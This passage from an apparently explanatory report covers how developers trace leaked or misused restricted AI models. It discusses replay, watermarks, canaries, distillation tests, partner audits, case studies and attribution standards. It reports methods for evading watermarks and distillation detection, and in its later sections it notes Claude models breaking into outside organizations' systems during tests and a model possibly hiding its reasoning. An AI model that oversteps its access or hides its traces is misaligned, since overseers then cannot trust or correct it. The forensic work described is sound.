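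Many tokens match even with the wrong seed, because the next word is often obvious, but the right seed matches enough more that the two are hard to confuse. In a 100-token answer, for example, a wrong seed might match about 60 tokens and the right one about 98.

The match is not perfect because computers round numbers, and the order of the calculations can change with the hardware and with how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt through a large Qwen model 1,000 times with randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. For a more controlled system, *EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 runs that matched exactly on one type of chip, with tiny differences in the scores between chip types. But *Vosti* (2026) tested the modes for repeatable results in two popular serving programs and found that exact agreement still depended on the model and the software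 settings. An investigator should therefore count matching tokens rather than require an identical answer.

Karvonen and colleagues designed the test so that customers could check that a provider was running the right model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses a similar replay to detect the theft of weights. Replay is harder to use on a leaked answer, because the investigator needs the seed and the whole prompt, including any hidden instructions. A developer that has stored all of that has probably stored the answer too, and can search for it instead.

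Recomputing could be most useful for a customer with zero data retention. If the developer had recorded the seed with the request metadata, a claimant could supply the prompt and the answer, and the developer could test them against the seeds from that day's requests. The developer would have to start recording seeds before an incident.

Without the seed, a developer can still measure how likely its model was to write the text, but this is weaker evidence. Karvonen and colleagues found that detecting some changes to a model this way can take five to ten times as much text, and that adjusting the temperature could make an altered model pass. A public model closely related to the restricted one might be almost as likely to write the same text.

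### How a text watermark works

A watermark makes the output itself carry evidence, so the developer does not need to have kept the text. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the green-list method. The software does the following before each new token:

1. It combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a seed.
2. It uses the seed to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, containing perhaps a quarter of all tokens, and a red list.
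3. It adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
4. It picks the next token in the usual way.

A bonus of 2 multiplies each green token's probability relative to the red tokens by about 7.4. If many tokens would fit equally well, the chance of choosing a green one rises from 25% to about 71%. If a red token already had a 99% probability, the model will still choose it at least 93% of the time. The watermark therefore mostly affects choices that make little difference to the reader.

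To test a text, someone with the key recreates the green list for each token and counts how many tokens are green. They do not need the model or the prompt. If the text has *n* tokens, *G* of them green, and the green list contains a fraction *γ* of the vocabulary, the result is

*z* = (*G* − *γn*) / √(*nγ*(1 − *γ*)).

In a 200-token text with a quarter of the vocabulary marked green, chance would produce about 50 green tokens. If there are 80, *z* is (80 − 50) / √37.5, or about 4.9. Under the usual bell-curve approximation, an unmarked text would score this high about 5 times in 10 million. The approximation understates the probability this far from the average, and an exact calculation gives about 2 in a million.

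Both figures assume that each token is an independent trial, but repetition can break this assumption. If the word "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that uses the name 30 times gains 30 green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once. An investigator should also run the test on similar texts known to be unmarked, such as articles people wrote before the model existed.

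### Which developers mark their text

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbots since 2024 with a method called SynthID-Text. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that Google believed this was the first large-scale use of a text watermark.

SynthID-Text chooses each token through a tournament. The model proposes several candidates, often including duplicates, and a secret key and the preceding tokens determine each candidate's score. The candidates compete in pairs over several rounds, with new scores in each round, and the winner is added to the text. Watermarked text therefore contains more high-scoring tokens than chance would produce. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) explains that the method changes only how the software picks tokens, so the developer does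 not have to retrain the model. According to Nature Asia, Google compared about 20 million Gemini responses and found no loss of quality in the version designed to preserve it.

Anthropic has adopted a version of the same method. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) reports that the company says models released after 2 August 2026 carry the watermark. In late September, Anthropic still listed two older models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, as having no text watermark, but by 8 November it listed both as marked. Mythos Preview came out in April, so anything the Discord group copied that month probably has no such mark. Other developers may mark text without saying so.

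It is hard for an outsider to tell from the output which model produced it. Desyatirikov tried to detect Anthropic's watermark without the key by asking Claude to write a number and then choose one of four words. A watermark should make the choice depend on the digits just before it. The first ten versions of the test detected no watermark on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. In a redesigned version, the model's preference for one word shifted by up to 57 percentage points depending on the last digit. The shifts were only 7 and 12 points on the two models that Anthropic listed as unwatermarked at the time.

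Fable's shift looks like a watermark, but the test didn't meet the conditions Desyatirikov had set for a positive result, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some digits more often than others. An open Qwen model with no watermark also showed a shift of 59 points on a similar test. The best evidence came after Anthropic listed the two older models as marked, when one of them developed a shift as large as Fable's without any refusals. This makes a watermark the most likely explanation, but reaching that conclusion took thousands of requests. A journalist with one leaked answer would need the developer to run the test.

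Even a positive result from the developer may not identify a restricted model. If Fable and Mythos use the same key, the developer cannot tell from the mark which one produced the output. Anthropic has not disclosed how it assigns keys.

### Giving each user a different mark

A developer that gives each user or partner a separate watermark key can test a leaked text against every key. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) develops the theory of watermarks that trace text to one user. It suggests that a simplified version might work with green lists, but does not test this.

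Testing more keys makes a false match more likely. If each test has a false positive rate of 5 in 10 million, testing 10,000 innocent users' keys produces an expected 0.005 false matches, and the exact calculation gives about 0.02. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a lower threshold, a *z* of 4, which an unmarked text exceeds about 3 times in 100,000. That rate is acceptable for one key, but testing 10,000 keys would produce an expected 0.3 false matches and about a one in four chance of implicating at least one innocent user.

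The length of the text matters even more. In every row of the table, 40% of the tokens are green, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The probabilities are exact.

| Tokens in the text | Green tokens | Chance of at least that many in unmarked text | Expected false matches among 10,000 keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1.4% | About 140 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.07% | About 7 |
| 200 | 80 | 0.0002% | About 0.02 |
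| 400 | 160 | About 3 in 100 billion | Practically none |

A paragraph of 50 tokens is therefore nearly useless for picking one user out of 10,000. It could still help if the investigator already suspected one partner for other reasons, because there would be only one key to test. The investigator can also combine several leaked answers into one longer text, as long as they all come from the same account.

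A watermark that identifies the user remains in the text after the logs expire. If the Discord group had used a model that marked each partner's text differently, and one of the model's long answers surfaced a year later, the developer could still trace it to the vendor, provided it had kept the keys and a record of which partner had each one. But like a log entry, the watermark identifies only an account, and many of the partner's outputs could be in public documents.

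### Code, paraphrase and forgery

Watermarks work poorly on predictable text, because the software has few choices to influence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a standard line of code for adding up a list of numbers, which a person and a model would write in almost the same way. With a green list containing half the vocabulary, they detected the watermark in 98.4% of the 200-token passages of ordinary prose they generated. The passages they missed were mostly predictable, and included some that the model had memorized. This limit matters for models that developers restrict because of their hacking ability, since their most sensitive outputs are often code. An investigator might find more evidence of a watermark in the comments and explanation around the code.

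Rewriting also weakens a watermark. After Krishna and colleagues used DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, to thoroughly reword 300-token answers, detection of the green-list watermark fell from 100% to 56%. Searching a small archive of the original outputs still found 98% of the same answers. Both tests had a false positive rate of 1%, which is much too high for comparing thousands of users. A user-specific mark would need a lower rate, so it would probably be detected less often. These were small models by today's standards, but a leaker can now get better paraphrases from any chatbot. Rewriting an answer with another company's model may also add that company's watermark.

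In *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, Omidi, Dong and Wang prove that one way of scoring SynthID-Text's watermark becomes vulnerable when the number of tournament rounds increases, and describe an attack that defeats it. Developers can score the watermark in other ways, so the attack may not work on the versions in use. Still, a missing watermark is weak evidence that a text did not come from a marked model.

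Forgery is worse than removal because it could incriminate someone innocent. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) notes that attackers can learn some watermarks well enough to remove them or add them to other text. If each partner has its own key, someone who collects enough of one partner's published outputs might be able to imitate that partner's mark. The false positive rates above cover only coincidental matches. A *z* of 10 therefore doesn't rule out forgery, since a good forgery would score as high as the real mark.

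The easiest way to frame a partner is to copy a genuine answer that the partner published and present it as the product of stolen access, which requires no forgery. The watermark test result would be correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that someone had stolen access.

If the developer still has the partner's outputs, it can search them for the marked text. Finding it there would show that the partner's account produced the text, though not who was using the account. If the records are complete and contain nothing similar, forgery becomes a serious possibility. Without those records, a watermark match is a good reason to question the partner but a poor basis for a public accusation.

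### Canaries in each partner's copy

Canaries are simpler than watermarks for tracing leaked documents and instructions. The developer gives each partner a slightly different copy, and if the detail unique to one copy appears elsewhere, the developer knows that copy was the source.

Each partner's guide to a restricted model could include a fake model name, different for every partner. Nobody would normally have a reason to request that name, so a request for it would suggest that the sender had read that partner's guide. The log would record the attempt even though it failed. This could have been useful in the Mythos Preview case, in which the group reportedly guessed the model's location from a naming format exposed in a breach. The fake name should be random enough that nobody could guess it.

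Canaries can also be harmless differences in wording. If a document has ten places where either of two phrases would do, the developer can make 1,024 different copies. If a leaker quotes only a paragraph with three of those places, about six of 50 partners with randomly assigned versions would have copies that match it.

Obvious canaries are easy to remove. In *Logit Laundering*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted random 40-character strings into 100 paragraphs, and a simple filter removed them all. A filter for unusual characters worked equally well against another type of hidden marker. Changes in ordinary wording should be harder to spot, but two partners could find them by comparing their copies. A missing canary is therefore weak evidence. A canary that turns up is strong evidence of which copy leaked, although somebody may have stolen that copy from the partner.

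### When someone trains another model on the outputs

A person with unauthorized access may use thousands of the restricted model's answers to distill it into another model, without publishing any of them. The developer then has to look for signs of those answers in the other model.

A watermark can help, because a model trained on marked text tends to pick up a slight preference for the watermark's green tokens, an effect researchers call radioactivity. The developer gets the suspect model to produce a large amount of text, since the preference may be too slight to detect in one answer, and counts the green tokens. If 25.5% of 100,000 tokens are green when 25% would be expected by chance, *z* is about 3.7, which an independent model would exceed about once in 8,000 tries. *A Statistical Hypothesis Testing Framework for Data Misappropriation Detection* (2025) shows how to run such a test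 when the suspect model has only partly picked up the watermark.

Even without a watermark, models use some tokens more often than others, as the unmarked Qwen model in Desyatirikov's test showed, so a bias of half a percentage point might have nothing to do with the watermark. The developer should repeat the count with several keys it has never used. If the suspect model overuses the real key's green tokens but not those of the unused keys, training on marked text becomes a much better explanation.

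Another approach doesn't need a watermark. A model usually predicts text it was trained on better than similar text it wasn't trained on. The developer can therefore compare how well the suspect model predicts outputs sent to the suspicious accounts with how well it predicts comparable outputs that were never released.

This works well if the other model trained on the exact text, but badly if someone rewrote the text first. In *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 model on Wikipedia articles, either in their original form or rewritten in a lyrical style. They tried five tests, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The tests scored between 0.97 and 1 on the original articles but between 0.52 and 0.60 on the rewritten ones, although the content was largely the same.

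Li and colleagues partly solved this by searching for the style of rewriting and testing the model on texts rewritten in the same style. The method consistently improved detection across several model families. But in a real investigation, nobody would know what kind of rewriting had taken place, or whether any had, and trying many styles makes a chance result more likely.

The owner of the suspect model can also hide the evidence after training. Hu, Wang and colleagues adjusted models' output during generation so that it no longer favored the marked tokens. Watermark tests then gave no significant results, while the models kept much of what they had learned. These models were small, with at most about 3 billion parameters, but there is no obvious reason the method would fail on larger ones. To run the test without the adjustment, an auditor would need the model's weights, not just the ability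 to send it requests.

A positive result also doesn't show how the outputs were obtained. Answers from popular models are widely posted online, so a company could train on them by accident. This explanation is less plausible for a restricted model, because few of its outputs are public, but it becomes plausible again if the restricted model shares a key with a public one. If each user had a separate key, the developer could in principle check whose outputs the other model had learned from. But the mark would be fainter than in the original text, and the test would need more data.

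The developer's records are probably better evidence of distillation than the other model. If a group of linked accounts sent a million systematic requests, the logs record those requests even if the resulting model never appears. Similarity between the two models can then support the case.

### How a leaked Mistral model was identified

In January 2024, a model appeared online with no credible account of its origin, and outsiders tried to identify it from its answers. According to VentureBeat, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of the model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face on about 28 January. An anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link to them the same day. Early tests suggested that it was one of the best downloadable models.

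Two clues pointed to the French company Mistral. According to the page, the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and people guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantizing a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it can run on cheaper machines. Neither clue was strong, because anyone can copy a prompt format or choose a suggestive name.

On 30 January, an X user called Teortaxes compared miqu's answers with those of Mistral Medium, a model that the public could use online but not download. Both models could solve the same standard puzzles, but Teortaxes thought a prankster could have arranged that. Their identical phrasing in Russian persuaded him that they were the same model (Demirkol, 2024, *Mistral Medium leak confirmed*). This was a sensible test because a faker would be unlikely to think of matching the Russian phrasing.

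In a Hugging Face discussion started by the user mrfakename, some people thought miqu was a leak of Mistral Medium, and others thought somebody had made it by merging existing models. One suggested that it had been trained on Mistral Medium's outputs, which would also explain the similar style. Miqu's answers alone could not easily settle this, because a good distilled copy might share much of the original's phrasing.

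Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, ended most of the speculation on 31 January by writing on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. On the Hugging Face page, Mensch suggested that the poster "might consider attribution" but did not demand that the files be taken down.

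Demirkol wrote in the headline that the Mistral Medium leak was confirmed, but Mensch, as quoted, said only that miqu was an old Mistral model. The Decoder reports that miqu beat Mistral Medium in some community tests, which is a reason to doubt that the two were identical. The outsiders were right that miqu came from Mistral, and probably right that it was closely related to Mistral Medium.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) later checked part of Mensch's account using the models' weights. The paper develops tests of whether two models were trained from separate random starting points. Its main method matches up the internal units of the two models and measures whether they line up in the same order, which would be extremely unlikely if the models were unrelated. Among 21 models, the method correctly identified all 69 related pairs, and it confirmed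 that miqu derived from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. This is much stronger evidence than similar answers, but any model built from Llama 2 could produce the same result. The link to Mistral still rests mainly on Mensch's word, which is credible because he was admitting to an embarrassing leak.

The watermark's role is less clear. Mensch said that the copy was watermarked and that a customer's employee had leaked it, but in the quoted posts he did not say that the watermark had identified the customer. The customer might have confessed, or Mistral might have given that version to only one company. He also did not say whether the watermark was in the weights or in the text the model produced. In the Hugging Face thread *Might consider attribution*, one user asked whether quantizing the model had removed the watermark, and another replied that Mistral itself had given partners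 a quantized version.

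## What can partners, vendors and cloud platforms be asked to show?

A log entry or a watermark often lets the developer trace access only to a partner company. A vendor may have let 45 people use a restricted model through a single API key. They all look like one customer on the developer's server, and only the vendor's sign-in records can show which of them was working at a given time. If a request went through a cloud platform, the only log of it may be in a customer's cloud account, which the developer cannot search. The investigation of the Mythos Preview report also concerned a vendor's environment.

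The law firm Lowenstein Sandler noticed a similar problem in the summer of 2026, after AI models had broken into outside companies during tests. The party that caused the harm held the main record and examined it only when an unrelated event prompted a review. The firm wrote that logs no one queries are useful only for reconstructing past events.

### Auditing a partner

The order of the steps in an audit matters because each step produces something the next one needs. In an invented example, a vendor tests a restricted model for its developer. The vendor's 45 approved employees use a web tool that forwards their requests with one shared key. The developer then receives a tip that an outsider used the model in April.

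The developer first sends the vendor a written notice to preserve evidence. The notice names the accounts, models and dates, and asks the vendor to stop automatic deletion, keep staff messages about the model and leave laptops and servers as they are. Rebuilding a server to fix the problem quickly may destroy the traces on it. The notice should go to the vendor's lawyer or head of security, because whoever runs the tool could be the person who lent out a login. The cloud platform and any subcontractors need a notice too. The vendor should reply with a list of records that have already expired.

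Next, the vendor supplies the list of approved people as it stood in April, since a current list would omit anyone who has since left. The developer compares it with the names it approved and with the accounts in the tool. Suppose the tool had 48 accounts, three more than were approved, and that two of those three belonged to former employees and the third was a shared account called "qa-test".

The investigator then uses device records and timesheets to match people to sessions, the periods between signing in and signing out. Of 610 sessions in April, 580 match an approved person on their usual device. The investigator needs an explanation for the other 30, of which 22 used "qa-test" and eight used a former employee's account.

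If there are too many sessions to check, the investigator can take a random sample, but it is likely to miss rare misuse. If 30 of the 610 sessions were misused, a sample of 60 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them, but if only three were misused, the chance would be about 27%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact, and that its security work had overlooked third-party evaluations most of all.

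The fourth step is to compare the vendor's request log with the developer's log and the bill. A bill usually shows totals, so this comparison works by day or account, not by individual request.

| Vendor's log | Developer's log | Bill | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Present | An ordinary request, which the session records should link to a user |
| Missing | Present | Present | Someone used the key outside the vendor's tool, or the vendor lost records |
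| Present | Missing | Missing | The request never reached the developer, or went to another company's model |
| Present | Missing | Present | The developer's log has a gap, or a cloud platform holds the entry |

Suppose the vendor's tool forwarded 18,240 requests in April, but the developer's log shows 18,900 from the same key, and the bill matches the log. The other 660 requests never went through the tool. Of these, 600 came from the vendor's own server at the same time each night, and an engineer can show that they were a scheduled test. The remaining 60 came from a home internet address on two evenings. Somebody probably copied the key, which checking the tool's sessions would not have revealed. A bill from the developer's own system is a weak check on the developer's log because both may depend on the same records, so a cloud platform's bill is more independent evidence.

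The investigator should collect the records before interviewing employees, to be able to check their answers. The investigator should speak to each employee separately and without their manager, who may have allowed them to share logins. Employees are more likely to admit lending a login if the vendor has promised not to dismiss them for it, though the vendor may be reluctant to promise this before it knows what happened.

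Finally, a named person at the vendor signs a finding that describes which records the audit covered, what it left out and what it concluded. In this example, the finding might state that the April logs were complete, that nobody inspected employees' home computers and that the sender of the 60 requests is unknown. If it didn't mention the home computers, readers could assume that the audit had ruled out more than it did.

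### Contract terms and narrow findings

A vendor with no duty to cooperate can refuse all of this or take months to comply. The contract should require separate logins for each person, a minimum period for keeping logs, prompt notice of incidents and cooperation from staff. It should also give the developer the right to audit the vendor and to receive any forensic report in full as soon as the vendor does. Subcontractors need the same obligations. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies check whether their agreements with model providers, evaluation vendors and testing platforms require notice when an incident in a vendor's environment reaches them, even if they have no contract with that vendor.

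After its models broke into other companies' systems, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic wants them to isolate their test environments, keep API keys outside those environments, check the configuration before every evaluation and monitor the model in real time. These measures should prevent some incidents and help testers detect others sooner. But the published list does not cover how long testers must keep logs or whether Anthropic may inspect them, and an investigator would need the logs to be preserved and accessible. Anthropic said it was developing similar practices for partners with access to Mythos 5.

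A large cloud platform is unlikely to let each developer inspect its machines. It is more realistic to ask the customer to export the existing logs and the history of its permissions and logging settings, which are often off by default.

Some vendors work for several competing AI developers and cannot show one developer another's data. An outside auditor can read the full logs and pass on only the relevant entries.

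Vendors also have an interest in a narrow finding, because a vendor that reports one careless employee on one day is more likely to keep the contract than one that reports weeks of shared logins. The developer may welcome the same finding because it confines the problem to another company's systems. To guard against this, the developer should write down its questions before the audit starts and make sure they cover other keys, models and dates.

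### Okta and Sitel

Okta, which manages sign-ins for other companies, had to rely on a vendor's evidence in 2022. Some of its customer support engineers were contract workers from a company called Sitel. (A 2023 intrusion into Okta's own support system was a separate incident.)

According to the timeline Okta (2022) published in March, the first alert came at 23:18 UTC on 20 January. Someone had tried to add a password to a Sitel engineer's Okta account from a new location. The engineer did not accept the resulting sign-in challenge, so the attempt failed. Okta suspended the account 70 minutes after the alert. Later on 21 January, it sent Sitel technical signs of the attack, and Sitel said it had hired a forensic firm.

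The firm investigated until 28 February and dated its report 10 March. On 17 March, Okta received only a summary, and it later said it should have moved faster to understand it. On 22 March, the hacking group LAPSUS$ published screenshots from a Sitel engineer's computer, which the summary had not included. Okta received the full report nine hours later, about 60 days after it had sent Sitel the signs of the attack. Okta's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022) says the company should have "more actively and forcefully compelled information from Sitel".

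According to the report, the intruder had access to Sitel's environment for five days, from 16 to 21 January. They had remotely controlled an engineer's computer that was already signed in to Okta, so Okta's logs probably recorded the intruder's actions as the engineer's. Okta assumed the worst and counted every customer whose account any Sitel employee had opened in SuperUser, Okta's internal support tool, during those days. After analyzing more than 125,000 log entries, it put the maximum at 366 customers, about 2.5% of the total. Okta called this number "overinclusive" because it included every customer whose account Sitel had opened for legitimate support work.

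In April, Okta (2022) reduced the number to two. A forensic firm hired by Okta concluded that the intruder controlled one workstation for 25 consecutive minutes on 21 January. In that time, the intruder opened two customers' accounts in SuperUser and saw limited information in other programs, such as Slack, but did not manage to change any settings or reset any passwords.

The estimate fell because the second investigation could separate the intruder's activity from everyone else's. Okta had started with the activity of all Sitel employees over five days, and the firm narrowed this to one computer for less than half an hour. Okta's SuperUser logs probably could not have shown this without evidence from the workstation, which Sitel owned and managed. Okta's remedy supports this explanation. It decided to manage the devices that outside companies use for its support work, so that it could report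 "actual impact, rather than potential impact".

The first number was a reasonable upper limit if the five-day window was right, and Okta had checked the window against its own logs. A developer could set a similar limit for a restricted model by counting every request from the vendor during the exposure period, then subtracting those it can tie to approved people.

The final number was favorable to Okta, which had commissioned the report, but Okta gave the report to every customer it had originally counted. It also gave each customer the SuperUser logs for its account to compare with its own records. Customers had no similar way to check the 25-minute figure. Okta gave the date of the intruder's control but not the time, so the public cannot tell whether suspending the engineer's account at 00:28 UTC that day ended it.

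Okta had stopped working with Sitel by 26 March, before the final report showed how limited the intrusion was. Other vendors could conclude that they may lose a contract over even a small incident, which gives them a reason to delay reporting one.

### The dispute over Cathedral

On 26 October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

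Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. It said Cathedral had not reached customer conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights. The main facts are therefore not in dispute, but the companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Chowdhary writes that Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good research practice.

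Anthropic and Cathedral also describe the timing differently. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a business program. Both accounts could be true if Cathedral counted only the successful attempt.

Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that the company shut off the access "the same day". "Some" implies that the monitoring missed the rest or flagged it later. "The same day" could mean the day of the alert or the day of Cathedral's report. If it means the day of the report, and that was later than the day of the alert, the alert alone did not stop the intrusion.

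Cathedral was only months old, but Tangermann reports that investors valued it at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies were using its services. A dramatic result would help Cathedral sell more of its services, while Anthropic had a reason to minimize the damage. An unnamed Trump administration official suggested that if such a new company could do this, China might soon do the same. This possibility is a reason to look for other intruders, but Anthropic said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

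Records could settle much of this dispute. The software vendors, whose names are not public, may have logs of every file Cathedral's agents opened, and Cathedral should have the agents' transcripts. Comparing the two would show whether Cathedral took more than it needed and whether it disclosed all its tests. According to Chowdhary, Cathedral worked under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure program, which allows outsiders to test Anthropic's systems and report what they find. If the program required full disclosure, the comparison could also help show whether Cathedral did only what it was permitted to do.

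Neither company is reported to have said that Cathedral used a restricted model. But messages about such models could help someone else find one, as the naming formats from the Mercor breach reportedly did in the Mythos Preview case.

### What an outside investigator adds

The 2026 incidents in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems led to separate inquiries by Anthropic, its testing partner and an outside investigator. Anthropic identified the partner as the security firm Irregular and attributed the open internet connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. It said neither had known about the connection and both could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

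Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but The Stack's news article about the disclosure, *Anthropic*, says that Anthropic "blamed" Irregular. Irregular began its own investigation but does not appear to have published findings. In a brief statement quoted by PBS, it called for "closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem".

Parallel inquiries are useful when each company has different evidence. Anthropic had the transcripts, and Irregular presumably had more of the records of the test environment's configuration. But neither company is well placed to judge whose job it was to close the connection. The contract and any messages from before the tests would be better evidence of that than what either company's staff remember.

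In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents independently. Anthropic says METR can see a wide range of transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and that Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. Without transcripts from outside that period, METR would have to accept Anthropic's view of when the problem began and ended. The initial term is eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

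Even preparing for an outside review can help, because a company that has to explain its files to an outsider may notice what is absent, as Anthropic did with the transcripts its first search had missed.

An outsider can also challenge the company's reasoning. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it found the evidence reasonably complete but thought Anthropic had been imprecise about when its Opus 4 model could hide its reasoning, and that some conclusions might be overconfident. METR also judged that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked, which readers of a redacted report cannot check for themselves.

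Anthropic's explanation of the 2026 incidents shows why such challenges are worthwhile. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model alignment failures, and said Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, after more analysis, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic corrected this itself, but an outside reviewer might have questioned the explanation before publication.

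Records that the company never supplied are harder for a reviewer to detect. The reviewer can ask for the billing system's total request count before receiving the logs, then check that the logs match it. The reviewer can also choose random dates and watch an employee export the records for those dates, or get logs directly from a vendor or an affected organization. If the company controls every source, the reviewer can still find contradictions, but cannot rule out that the company omitted the same records from all of them.

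Even genuine company files can contain false information. METR also investigated the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR spent six days at OpenAI, without payment, and that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. An investigator who relied on the transcripts alone could have been misled. In an access investigation, one can guard against this by comparing the vendor's session records with network or billing data from another company.

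Outside review of this kind also depends on the company's consent. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic announced its agreement with METR one day after the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK AI Security Institute. The timing does not show that the two decisions were connected, but a company that can choose its reviewers may choose those it expects to be sympathetic.

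In July, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate such incidents, including what access they might need and how they should share their findings. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least act as reviewers. A developer that agreed to this before an incident would have less freedom to choose a reviewer or limit the questions once it knew what the records contained.

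## How sure must one be before naming who did it?

A developer and its partners can agree on every log entry and still not know who was behind the access. Accusing a person, a company or a government is a much bigger step than suspending an account, so an investigator needs stronger evidence for it.

### From an account to a state

Attribution can stop at any of five levels, and evidence for one does not by itself establish the next.

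| Level | Evidence that can establish it | Why the next level may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A request log that records the key | A thief or borrower may have used the key from another machine |
| Machine | Network records, or traces on the computer itself | Several people may share the machine, or it may forward strangers' requests |
| Person | Messages, sign-ins from a personal device, an admission | The person may have acted without the employer's knowledge |
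| Organization | Internal instructions, company payments, the results in its products | A company can act without telling its government |
| State | Orders, funding, intercepted communications | |

Uncertainty grows along this chain. Suppose an investigator is 95% sure which machine used an account. If that is right, the investigator is 90% sure who was using the machine, and if that is right too, 80% sure that the person was following an employer's instructions. The probability that all three conclusions are correct is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68%. If there is then a 60% chance that the employer had told its government, the probability that all four are correct is only about 41%. But an investigator with direct evidence can skip levels. A leaked memo ordering the work would implicate the company even if nobody knew which employee had run the accounts.

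In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), the security scholars Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan describe attribution as gradually reducing uncertainty. They divide it into tactical questions about how an intrusion worked, operational questions about what the intruder was doing and what resources it took, and strategic questions about who was responsible and why. Technicians can often answer the tactical questions alone, but answering the strategic ones also requires people who understand politics and the suspect's motives. Rid and Buchanan also consider communication part of attribution. Publishing details can make an accusation more credible and let others correct it, but it can also teach intruders how to avoid detection.

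### Confidence and proof

US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, "very likely" 80% to 95%, and "almost certainly" 95% to 99%. Confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment are. Someone who has examined a fair coin can be highly confident that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. Under the directive, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They must also describe the quality of their sources, separate facts from assumptions and consider other explanations.

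The plaintiff in a US civil case normally has to show that a claim is more likely than not (just over 50%). Many states require "clear and convincing" evidence for fraud. Criminal prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, a standard that courts generally refuse to express as a number. In court the accused can also see the evidence and challenge it, which a company's own statement of "high confidence" does not allow. To restrict exports to a foreign company through the Commerce Department's Entity List, the US government needs only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company acts against US national security or foreign policy interests.

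None of these standards tells a developer when to name someone. That depends on the consequences. If *p* is the probability that the accusation is right, *B* the benefit of naming the right party and *H* the harm of naming the wrong one, naming does more good than harm on average when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If a mistaken suspension does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold for suspending an account is 50% confidence. If wrongly accusing a company in public does nine times as much harm as a correct accusation does good, the threshold for accusing it is 90%. A developer can therefore reasonably suspend an account with much less confidence than it needs to name a suspect publicly.

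### The distillation accusations of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic publicly accused several Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, that is, to train their own models on its answers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The Claude models involved were available to the public elsewhere, but the problem of attribution is the same as for a restricted model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It reported over 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Anthropic attributed each campaign to a company "with high confidence", citing network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, similar observations by other companies.

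Anthropic made the next accusation in a letter dated 10 June to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wrote that operators "affiliated with" Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had carried out 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The letter became public two weeks later, when Bloomberg and Reuters reported seeing it.

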